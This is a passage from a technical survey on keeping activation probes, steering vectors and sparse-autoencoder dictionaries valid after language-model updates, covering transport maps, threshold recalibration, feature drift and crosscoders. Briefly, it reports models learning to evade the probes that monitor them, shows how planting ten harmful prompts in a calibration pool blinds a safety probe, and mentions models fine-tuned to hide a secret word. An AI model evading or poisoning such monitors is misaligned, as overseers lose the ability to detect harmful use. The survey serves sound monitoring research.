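A Procrustes map could exactly undo the rotation that SliceGPT applies to a model. It couldn't undo the rescaling of individual ReLU neurons, and it might not be able to undo the matrix in Roeder, Metz and Kingma's identifiability theorem, which need not be a rotation. Restricting the map to rotations also helps prevent spurious matches, because a flexible enough map can make almost any two sets of activations match.

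A linear probe doesn't need the whole map. Its score on a mapped activation is w · (h′A) + b, which equals (Aw) · h′ + b, so only the vector Aw matters. For the ridge map,

Aw = (H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹ H′ᵀ(Hw)

and Hw is the list of the old probe's scores, apart from the constant b. This is the formula for predicting those scores from the new activations. Fitting a ridge map and then applying the old probe is therefore the same as training a new probe with the old probe's scores as its labels. The new probe copies the old one's mistakes along with everything else.

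### What the prompts leave open

The map depends heavily on the prompts used to fit it, as the two-coordinate model from earlier shows. Its old activation is (p, s), where p marks personal data and s marks a formatted number, and the old probe reads the first coordinate. Update A changes the activation to (s, p). If the engineers fit a map using only weather reports and texts that contain a name and a phone number, the new activations equal the old ones on every prompt they use.

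The identity map and the map that swaps the two coordinates both fit these prompts without error. In Procrustes, one of the two singular values is zero, so the two maps tie. Shire and Kim break such ties by taking the orthogonal map closest to the identity, which is sensible for most updates but wrong for this one. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives a map midway between the two, which averages the coordinates.

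| Text | Old probe, old model | Identity map | Swap | Ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name and phone number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Name and home address | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Order confirmation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

One address is enough to determine the map. Its old activation is (1, 0) and its new one is (0, 1), so the map has to send (0, 1) to (1, 0). The map also has to send (1, 1) to (1, 1), and the only linear map that does both swaps the two coordinates. The order confirmation now scores 0, as it should, although the engineers never used one to find the map. They didn't have to label the address either, because the old model already distinguished it from the other texts.

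Real activations are noisy, and one unusual prompt among hundreds may have little influence on the map. If λ is 1 and there are very many texts with a name and phone number, the ridge map gives the address 0.67 and the order confirmation 0.33. The engineers would want many prompts that have only one of the two properties.

Update B changes the activation to (s, s), so an address and a weather report now produce the same activation. No map, linear or not, can recover p, because a map sends equal inputs to equal outputs. If the prompts include addresses, the engineers will see an error that no map can eliminate, but if p equals s in every prompt, they will see nothing wrong.

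A map therefore has the same blind spots as the prompts behind it. Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help.

### Repairing the ranking

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, property, update, layer and other factors, fitting one map for each model, update and layer. The prompts used to fit the maps were separate from those used to evaluate the probes. In 105 cases, the old probe hadn't lost enough AUC to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or its AUC rose back above 0.70.

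| Property | Cases repaired, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 51 |
| Harmful requests | 27 |
| High stakes | 24 |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 |

The standard for a repair is lenient, but the results for the two most fragile properties were well above it. The best label-free repair restored the AUC of personal-data probes to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Probes for harmful requests ended at 0.954–0.958, slightly above the original 0.951.

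Duan also tried two kinds of map that should fail: one fitted after pairing each old activation with the new activation of a different prompt, and a random rotation. The probes performed much worse with either map than with no repair, so the success depends on matching the two models text by text. But a map that confuses two coextensive properties would also pass this control.

Other evidence is more mixed. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission, *Fighting the Drift* (2026), that reused probes across the post-training stages of two models. Realignment closed much of the performance gap between the old probe and a retrained one, but its performance sometimes levelled off below the retrained probe's and was sometimes worse than using the old probe unchanged.

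### Repairing the threshold

A map can repair the old probe's ranking of prompts and still leave the probe raising the wrong number of false alarms. Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map on stored harmless prompts, kept the old probe and threshold, and measured how many other harmless prompts the probe now flagged. They did this for the 18 main comparisons between public models and for nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B.

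| Updates | Ridge: rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 | Procrustes: rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, first half of the study | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Public models, second half | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own fine-tuned models | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The AUC stayed within Duan's limits every time. This is little evidence that the maps work, because the unmodified probes had already met the same limits. Shire and Kim's study therefore doesn't test whether realignment can restore a degraded ranking. Duan's study doesn't report how many false alarms the repaired probes raise at their old thresholds.

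A threshold set on the old scores flags fewer prompts when applied to scores mapped by ridge regression, because predictions from a least-squares fit vary less than the quantities they predict. If the mapped scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the old ones, their standard deviation is 0.9 times as large. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and flagged 1% of harmless prompts is now 2.59 standard deviations above the mean and flags about 0.5%. Some harmful prompts that used to exceed the threshold no longer do.

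A Procrustes map can't shrink activations, and it missed the target less often than the ridge map, but shrinkage is at most part of the explanation. One of Shire and Kim's registered predictions about how far each map would narrow the scores failed, and which map did better in the first half of the study depended on how strongly they had penalised the probe's weights. The ridge map also seems to have changed the shape of the distribution of harmless scores. After Procrustes, the mean and spread of these scores were enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case, but after ridge this held in only 56% to 63% of cases for the public models.

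Setting a new threshold on the stored harmless prompts, as described earlier, worked better for this purpose. Shire and Kim also tried prompts that were easier to obtain, and other corrections, on the nine comparisons in the first half of the study. In the table, 1 means the false-positive rate was exactly on target.

| What the company recomputes | Prompts used | Rate relative to target |
|---|---|---|
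| The threshold | Stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| The threshold | New harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| The mean and spread of each activation entry | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| The mean and spread of each activation entry | Live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.74 to 24.36 |
| The score at the threshold's old rank | Live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
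| The score at the threshold's old rank | Live traffic, 1% harmful before, 5% after | 0.12 to 0.31 |

Both methods that use live traffic give inaccurate scores when the share of harmful prompts in that traffic differs from the share in the probe's training set. Half of the training prompts were harmful, so harmless prompts normally lie below the average. Recomputing the average from mostly harmless traffic moves it closer to the harmless prompts, which raises their scores.

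The rank method is accurate as long as the share of harmful prompts stays the same. A probe that flags 1% of harmless prompts and 40% of harmful ones flags about 1.4% of traffic when 1% of prompts are harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5%, harmful prompts fill most of the top 1.4% of scores. The method then sets a higher threshold, and most harmful prompts are not flagged.

A new threshold can't make the updated model separate harmful from harmless prompts any better. In most of the nine comparisons, the probe caught about as many harmful prompts as before the update, or more, but on a second data set the Mistral probe caught 63%, down from 71%. The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless prompts the company receives.

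The prompt pools also have to be secure. When Shire and Kim planted ten high-scoring harmful prompts in a pool of 1,000, the new threshold ended up above the scores of all the genuinely harmless prompts, and the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful ones. Planting up to ten such prompts in the pool for a realignment map changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases.

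If an update damages both the ranking and the threshold, the obvious approach is to fit a map and then set a new threshold on the mapped scores.

### Probes made of examples

Engineers can also avoid fitting a map by defining the probe through examples. Leask and Al Moubayed found that they could rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations while keeping its accuracy. To rebuild the probe in an updated model, engineers can run the same texts through it and sum the new activations using the same weights.

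In the two-coordinate model, the activation of the text with a phone number minus that of the order confirmation is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), the old probe's direction. After Update A, the same subtraction gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), where personal data now lies. After Update B, it gives (0, 0), so the recipe's failure is visible. The recipe works because its two texts differ in p and agree in s. Subtracting the activation of a weather report from that of a text with a name and phone number would give (1, 1) in all three models, so it would not distinguish them.

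Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are invariant to affine transformations, which combine a linear map with a uniform shift. A direction computed as the difference between two activations moves with the space. If every activation h becomes hA + t, the shift t cancels and the difference is multiplied by A. However, if texts are scored with a plain dot product, the scores stay the same for all texts only if A preserves lengths and angles.

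They conclude that, in some cases, simple transformations of this kind explain part of the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models, and that the structure of the space changes less than other methods suggest. This fits Duan's repairs, and both results indicate that at least part of the loss is due to relocation.

### Angles to shared anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, describe each text by its similarity to a fixed list of reference texts, called anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* uses the angle between two activations u and v,

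arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, and the researchers train a linear probe on these lists. Rotating the activation space, or multiplying every activation by the same number, doesn't change the angles. To use the probe on another model, engineers run the anchors through that model once. They don't need labels, a fitted map, or the old model.

The two models' activations can have different lengths. In the main version of the method, the researchers join the activations from all layers into one long list before measuring angles, so they don't have to match layers between the models. The probe could therefore still work after a change of architecture.

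The researchers tested transfer between independently trained models, which is harder than transfer across most updates. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUC above chance that the same kind of probe reached in its own model. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 is 0.40 above chance, so keeping 85% of that means an AUC of 0.84.

The average combines tasks with very different results. Probes that predicted the correct answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, had an AUC of 0.962 in their own model and 0.959 in others. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, leaving about 58% of the original margin over chance. The information was still present in each target model, because a probe trained there could extract it much better than the transferred probe did.

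These probes also lost less than ordinary ones when the researchers updated a model by quantisation, LoRA or QLoRA.

The choice of anchors matters, just as the choice of prompts does for a map. If the only anchor is a text with a name and phone number, at (1, 1), then an address at (1, 0) and an order confirmation at (0, 1) are both 45 degrees from it. Adding the address as a second anchor separates them, because the address is 0 degrees from that anchor and the order confirmation is 90 degrees from it. These angles stay the same after Update A.

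### Carrying steering vectors across

A probe reads an activation and a steering vector changes it, so they need different translations. Suppose the update turns every old activation h into hB, for some invertible matrix B. The probe's weights w must then become B⁻¹w to give the same scores, and a steering vector v must become vB. For example, if the update doubles the first coordinate, a probe reading that coordinate needs half the weight, but a steering vector along it must be twice as long. The two translations are the same only when B is a rotation or reflection.

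To use an old steering vector in the new model, engineers therefore fit a second map, from the old activations to the new ones. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned maps of this kind to transfer interventions between models, fitting a separate map for each pair. Liu and Sreedhar added directions at a fixed scale without a map, so their failure to steer the distilled model doesn't show that a mapped vector would fail.

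A single vector may be too simple for some concepts, though. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how a change of context moves a model's representation of a word. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that asked about things such as the word's category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They then subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in each of the others. Different words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation.

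The pattern of these movements was nevertheless similar across models. To predict how a word w moves in a target model, Hu and colleagues took the average

φ̂(w) = Σⱼ sⱼ φ′(wⱼ) / Σⱼ |sⱼ|

where φ′(wⱼ) is the displacement of another word wⱼ in the target model, and sⱼ measures how closely w and wⱼ move in the same direction in the source model. If "funeral" moves like "grave" and unlike "picnic" in the source, the method predicts that it does so in the target too. The source model supplies only the similarities, so the method needs no map between the two spaces.

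Hu and colleagues used 80% of the words for the average and predicted the displacements of the rest. For displacements from Qwen2.5-7B to three other models, the predictions matched the real size and direction better than chance at every depth they tested. Predictions made with shuffled similarities or random vectors were close to useless.

These were all separate base models, not versions of the same one. The method might also help detect changes caused by an update. If most words moved as predicted and one did not, the update might have changed what the model associates with that word. But the method depends only on relations between words, so it would miss a change that preserved those relations but altered what the words refer to.

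### When nobody can pair the activations

Every map in this section requires running the same prompts through both versions. A company may have deleted the old model, or may not be allowed to keep its users' prompts. It can then only compare a summary of old activations on old traffic with new activations on new traffic, and any difference could come from the model, the traffic or both.

Suppose a probe's average score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between spring and autumn. If the old model were still available, engineers could run it on the autumn traffic. A result of 0.3 would mean that the traffic accounts for 0.1 of the rise and the update for the other 0.3. They could also run the new model on the spring traffic, which might give a different split, because an update can affect some kinds of text more than others.

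*Decomposing Representation Drift via Interventions* describes a method for estimating how much drift comes from the environment and how much from the model, without paired activations. The method uses a causal model in which the environment that produces the data and the network that produces the representations are separate variables. Drift from the environment is the effect of changing the data while holding the network fixed, and drift from the model is the effect of changing the network while holding the environment fixed. The method estimates both effects by variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to one that is too hard to compute exactly.

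The researchers prove that their estimates approach the true values as the data grow, under the assumptions of their causal model. These include "relative identifiability", without which the decomposition isn't well defined. They also derive bounds that relate each part of the drift to performance on later tasks. The method could help where Shire and Kim's traffic-based repairs failed, since those repairs treat a change in the traffic as a change in the model. But it measures drift and doesn't translate activations, so a company would still need another way to repair its probe.

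### Constraining the update

All these repairs happen after training. Developers can instead train the new model so that the old tools still fit it. Engineers who build search systems have worked on this for years and call it backward-compatible training. A search system stores a vector for every document and compares it with a vector for the user's query. Recomputing millions of stored vectors takes time, so a new query model should be able to search the old ones. One early method, BCT, trains the new model together with the old model's classifier, which keeps the new vectors usable in the old space.

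Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *RELAY*, apply the idea in stages to a system that finds images from captions. They first train a new query model against the old image vectors, using a learned projection into the old space. They then freeze the query model and train a new image model to match it. The same query vector can then search both old and new image vectors while the system gradually replaces the old ones. Once all the images have new vectors, an optional last stage trains the query model again without the projection.

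The measure of success is the share of captions for which the right image ranks first. Replacing only the query model raised this share by 8.7 to 10.2 percentage points in three upgrades. After the last stage, it was within one point of the share from ordinary joint training, so compatibility reduced it very little.

Retrieval was worse while the image vectors were being replaced. In an upgrade from CLIP to a Qwen model, the new query model ranked the right image first for 59.7% of captions in the old collection. Averaged over the replacement, the figure was 49.2%, slightly below the old system's 50.1%. Each set of vectors could still rank its own images well, but the two sets' scores were on different scales, so images from one set crowded out better matches from the other. A frozen threshold has the same problem with mismatched scales after an update. When Wang and colleagues calibrated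 each set's scores separately, the average rose to 62.3%.

For probes, the counterpart would be to fine-tune the language model with a penalty for changing the old probe's scores on a stored set of texts. If the scores didn't change, the developer wouldn't need a map or a new threshold. Duan mentions methods that protect refusal directions during fine-tuning, at least one of which constrains how activations project onto the direction.

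But a model trained on a probe's scores may learn to produce the right scores without preserving the property behind them. Shire and Kim cite several studies in which models learned during training to evade the probes monitoring them. This could also happen by accident under Update B, where the penalty would be zero unless the stored texts included one where p and s differ, such as a home address.

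## Shared feature dictionaries for two versions of a model

A transport map translates whole activations, so it can repair a probe without showing which concepts an update has affected. To compare two versions concept by concept, researchers split each activation into parts that people can interpret separately, usually with a feature dictionary called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

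An SAE is a small network trained on a model's activations at one layer. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common type, the TopK SAE. It computes a score for every feature from the activation h, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(h − c) + b)

E is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature, and b and c are lists of constants. The result z, called the sparse code, is a long list that consists almost entirely of zeros. A feature "fires" on a token if its entry in z isn't zero. The decoder D then rebuilds the activation:

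ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, so ĥ is c plus a sum of k directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature fires. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The SAEs that Galichin and colleagues trained have 65,536 features, of which 100 can fire on a token. This limit pushes training towards features that each account for something specific. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and give it a label, such as "Python programming". The label describes what the feature responds to in the model that produced the activations, so updating that model can make the label wrong.

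### Reusing the old dictionary

Training an SAE can take hundreds of millions of tokens, so researchers have tested whether the old one still works after an update. They run the new model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the old dictionary's reconstruction of it, and let the later layers finish. If L is the new model's normal next-token loss, L₁ its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss with the activation set to zero, the share of loss recovered is

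(L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to reconstruct activations in the chat version. The chat model's loss was 1.70 normally, 10.37 with an activation zeroed, and 1.80 with the base dictionary's reconstruction. The base dictionary therefore recovered 98.85% of the loss added by zeroing, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary. Zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well on this measure. The gap was larger in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction captures, at 60.9% for the base dictionary and 69.2% for the chat dictionary. Both results exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with abnormally large activations, on which the base dictionary failed. On Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between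 the base and chat versions, the base dictionary recovered only 25%.

Later results are similarly mixed. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports that a dictionary from the base version of Dream-7B worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as that version's own dictionary, except at the deepest layer. Dream-7B is a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a worse result for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After standard fine-tuning, the old dictionary's error was larger than the total variance of the activations, so predicting the average activation every time would have been more accurate. The paper also reports that about 80% of the semantic concepts were erased, judging by the overlap in features. But a frozen dictionary, like a frozen probe, can't show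 whether a concept was erased or moved. When fine-tuning included a penalty for changing the representations, the feature overlap was still only 0.67, even though a similarity measure that ignores rotations and scaling gave a perfect score of 1.0.

If the old dictionary fits the new model badly, researchers can transfer its weights with a fitted linear map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this between models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Researchers can also continue training the old dictionary on the new model. Kissane and colleagues did so with 5 million activations, whereas training a new dictionary took 800 million tokens. With the abnormal tokens included, explained variance rose from 32% to 65%, close to the 69% that the chat model's own dictionary reached.

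A retrained dictionary can reconstruct well while its individual features become less useful. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain this with a simplified linear autoencoder. Its features span a subspace, and any rotation of the features within that subspace gives the same reconstruction. Suppose that in the earlier two-coordinate model, with base activation (p, s), retraining replaces features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) with features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A home address, at (1, 0), now has the code (0.71, 0.71), and an order confirmation, at (0, 1), has (0.71, −0.71), so the first feature fires equally on both. A probe that reads the whole code can still tell them apart, but neither feature means "personal data" any longer.

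Gupte and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained it for five generations, each time on text that the previous generation had written, and trained a control model on real text for just as long. Relative to the control, the original dictionary fitted each generation worse than the one before. Retraining the dictionary removed most of the gap in reconstruction, and probes that used all its features did about as well as in the control, but probes limited to the one, two or five most useful features still did worse. In Gemma-2-2B, the original dictionary failed mainly in the later layers, and retraining mostly restored the performance of probes limited to a few features, too.

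These updates were harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 2.13 times the control's, so the model's behaviour had changed. Gupte and colleagues also trained each line of models only once.

### Perfect reconstruction with false labels

A dictionary can also mislead without being retrained, even if it reconstructs activations perfectly. Suppose a dictionary for the two-coordinate base model has feature 1, with the direction (1, 0) and the label "personal data", and feature 2, with the direction (0, 1) and the label "formatted number". Researchers apply it unchanged after Update A, which makes the activation (s, p), and after Update B, which makes it (s, s).

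| Text | Fires in the base model | Fires after Update A | Fires after Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Name and phone number | Both | Both | Both |
| Name and home address | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Neither |
| Order confirmation | Feature 2 | Feature 1 | Both |

The reconstruction error is zero in every case because the two directions can be combined to produce any activation in the space. Replacing the updated model's activations with their reconstructions doesn't change its output, so the dictionary recovers 100% of the loss. But after either update, feature 1 fires on formatted numbers, so its label is false.

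Reconstruction tests whether the old directions can still be combined to approximate the new activations well. A feature can keep the same direction while its referent changes, so to check the referent, researchers have to compare the texts on which the feature fires in each version and how changing it affects each version's output.

### Feature drift in chat models

Galichin and colleagues made both comparisons. They trained base dictionaries for six models, two each from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at an early, a middle and a late layer. Switching from ordinary web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. Both increases were very small for Qwen, perhaps because its base models had already been trained on many conversations.

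One explanation is that the chat model's activations are nearly the same as the base model's. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions on identical web text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. For these, they calculated an explained ratio,

‖h′ − ĥ′‖² / ‖h′ − h‖²

averaging the top and the bottom over tokens, where h is the base activation, h′ is the chat activation, and ĥ′ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of h′. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the old directions also captured much of what was new in the chat model.

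They also calculated an intersection ratio, which is the number of features that fired in both models divided by the number that fired in at least one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 features fire in each model, a ratio of 0.5 means about 67 fire in both, and 0.1 means about 18 do. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift, and that it doesn't need to create new ones.

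The intersection ratio probably overstates the drift, because it was calculated only for tokens whose activations had already moved apart, and any two activations that far apart would tend to have somewhat different features. The change may also be small after a narrow update. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly changed a small subset of features at the layer examined.

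Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For each feature in the base dictionary, they measured how much more strongly it fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, both in the base model and in the chat model. Only five features were in the top 64 for both models. They combined the directions in each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, then either removed the result from the chat model's activations or added it.

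| Features chosen by their firing in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts, direction removed | Refusals of harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Without any intervention, all answers to harmful prompts were safe. Removing the combination chosen in the chat model worked as well as removing the refusal direction. So directions that the base model already had can control refusal in the chat model, although they aren't the ones that respond most to harmful instructions in the base model. This may help explain why the base model's refusal direction had so little effect in Du and colleagues' steering experiments.

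The case study doesn't fully establish referent change, because it doesn't show what the 64 features responded to before fine-tuning. The two models also received the instructions in different formats, since base models have no chat template, and this could account for some of the difference in which features fired. A cosine of 0.51 also means the 64 directions account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, and the rest could include something new.

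### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both versions at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examine the original design, by Lindsey and colleagues. For each text x, the encoder reads the activations of both models and computes one firing strength fⱼ(x) for each feature j. The feature has a separate direction in each model, dⱼ in the old one and d′ⱼ in the new one, and the two reconstructions are

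ĥ(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + c
ĥ′(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d′ⱼ + c′

Training minimises the errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse:

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + μ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the new model, training should shrink dⱼ to zero. Minder and colleagues therefore sort features by their relative norm difference,

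½ [1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ‖, ‖d′ⱼ‖)]

They call features from 0.9 to 1 chat-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those from 0 to 0.1 base-only.

Unlike a frozen dictionary, a crosscoder can handle relocation. In the two-coordinate model, it could use one feature that fires on personal data and another that fires on formatted numbers.

| Feature fires on | Direction in the base model | Direction after Update A | Direction after Update B |
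|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Formatted numbers | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

After Update A, both features are shared, but their directions have swapped. After Update B, the personal-data feature appears only in the base model, which correctly indicates that the update erased it. Like transport maps, this method works only if some training texts have just one of the two properties. Otherwise, a single shared feature along (1, 1) fits both models perfectly after either update.

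### Shared features that look new

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look as if fine-tuning had created it. Minder and colleagues call the first way this happens complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with a firing strength of 1 should have a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With μ at 0.6, the best length for a direction whose true length is a is the one that minimises

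(a − d)² + 0.6d

This is a − 0.3, or zero if a is below 0.3. The chat direction shrinks to 0.7 and the base direction to zero, so the feature counts as chat-only even though the base model has it too.

The second way is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. When a shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model fires at strength 1, it adds μ(1 + 1) to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire on the same texts add μ + μ, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if training produces the pair instead, one old concept looks like a lost concept and a new one.

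To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, with a fixed average number per text. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so a weak one can survive. It also discourages using two separate features, one for each version, where a shared feature would do, because the pair takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

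To check the results, they measured how much of each apparently chat-only feature's chat direction they could find in the base model. They looked both in what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct and in what its other features had reconstructed. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original crosscoder failed this check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Because they searched only for the chat model's direction, the check could miss a concept that the base model represents along a different direction.

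They also tested whether these features affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added a set of features to it, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They ranked 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by relative norm difference. Adding the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens measured by 50%, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the original crosscoder, the bottom half reduced the divergence more than the top half, so its relative norms were a poor guide to what fine-tuning had changed.

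Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't represent a direction that fires on different texts in the two models, because it has only one firing strength for each feature and text. Suppose the base activation is (p, 0) and the updated one is (s, 0), so the first coordinate's referent has changed from personal data to formatted numbers. The crosscoder represents this as a base-only feature that fires on personal data and a chat-only feature that fires on formatted numbers, as if one representation had disappeared and an unrelated one had appeared. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish new features from old ones that fire in different patterns. Their chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B include several related to refusal, which Galichin and colleagues could control in the same model with old directions.

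One check would be to look for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same direction. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in the original crosscoder and took them as evidence of latent decoupling. That interpretation is right if both features fire on the same texts, but if they fire on different texts, the direction has a new referent.

### Small updates and new architectures

Crosscoders can also overlook real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that narrow fine-tuning may alter activations only slightly and on few texts. A feature for such a change hardly reduces the reconstruction error, so shared features take nearly all the places. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds a loss for failing to predict the change in activation from these features alone:

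‖(h′ − h) − Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (d′ⱼ − dⱼ)‖²

They tested it on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a peculiarity, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. In each model, they examined the three features whose relative norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model, and report that steering with such features consistently induced or suppressed the trained behaviour. Simpler methods that compare activations without a dictionary did about as well.

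Kassem and colleagues also steered the base model with the same directions. If this produces the behaviour, the direction already had that effect before fine-tuning, and the update changed the conditions under which it activates. They cite earlier evidence that this happens in emergent misalignment, where narrow training on harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly.

A frozen dictionary may not fit a replacement model with a different architecture, but a crosscoder can still connect the old model and the new one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 most Llama-specific features had on average 11% of their combined direction length in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for each model and fixed their directions in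 the other model at zero.

One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering with either had almost no effect in the other model. The Qwen feature appeared in all three training runs with different random starts, but the Llama feature appeared in only two. Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to test. They also stress that a reserved feature doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama can represent the party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

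### Following features through training

To follow features across many checkpoints, researchers need to decide what counts as the same feature. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activations into output scores. A dictionary trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate dictionaries for 32 checkpoints fitted well, but they needed many more active features and didn't number features consistently across checkpoints. A dictionary trained on all the checkpoints together kept the numbering consistent, but needed a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint.

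Another approach is to retrain one dictionary at each stage while keeping its features in the same order. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses this approach to study language models extended to handle images, and argues that it reveals rotations of individual features that a single shared decoder would average away. Keeping the order doesn't guarantee that feature 500 still responds to the same thing, and the method assumes that the update hasn't rotated the whole space.

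Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead matched features by what they respond to. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and recorded how strongly each feature fired on the same 20,000 tokens. Two features at neighbouring checkpoints could count as the same if their firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 features in each model stayed matched through most of training.

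These features already fired in nearly their final pattern after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. This is relocation, and it fits Wilam's finding that constructs stay readable while the neurons carrying them change. Stecher and colleagues then replaced the features' directions in the finished models with those from step 1,000. In the smaller model, this raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features altogether (0.90). A steering vector saved at step 1,000 would therefore have the wrong direction for the finished model, even though its label would still be correct.

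Stecher and colleagues picked the 50 features for their stable firing patterns, but most features overall didn't last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features that fired most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those that fired most narrowly. A label for something as specific as a phone number could therefore be harder to carry forward than one for a broad category. Some of the losses may come from the SAEs, because two SAEs trained on the same activations can produce different features.

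If each checkpoint is matched only to the next, a feature's referent can also change gradually, as happened with the name "Madagascar". If a feature's firing pattern correlates at 0.5 with its successor's, and the successor's correlates at 0.5 with the next one's, the correlation between the first and third could be as low as −0.5. Stecher and colleagues avoided this problem for the 50 stable features by also comparing each checkpoint directly with the final one. Even a high correlation reflects only the 20,000 tokens used to compute it, which may contain very few home addresses without a phone number.

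## Tests that tell one referent from another

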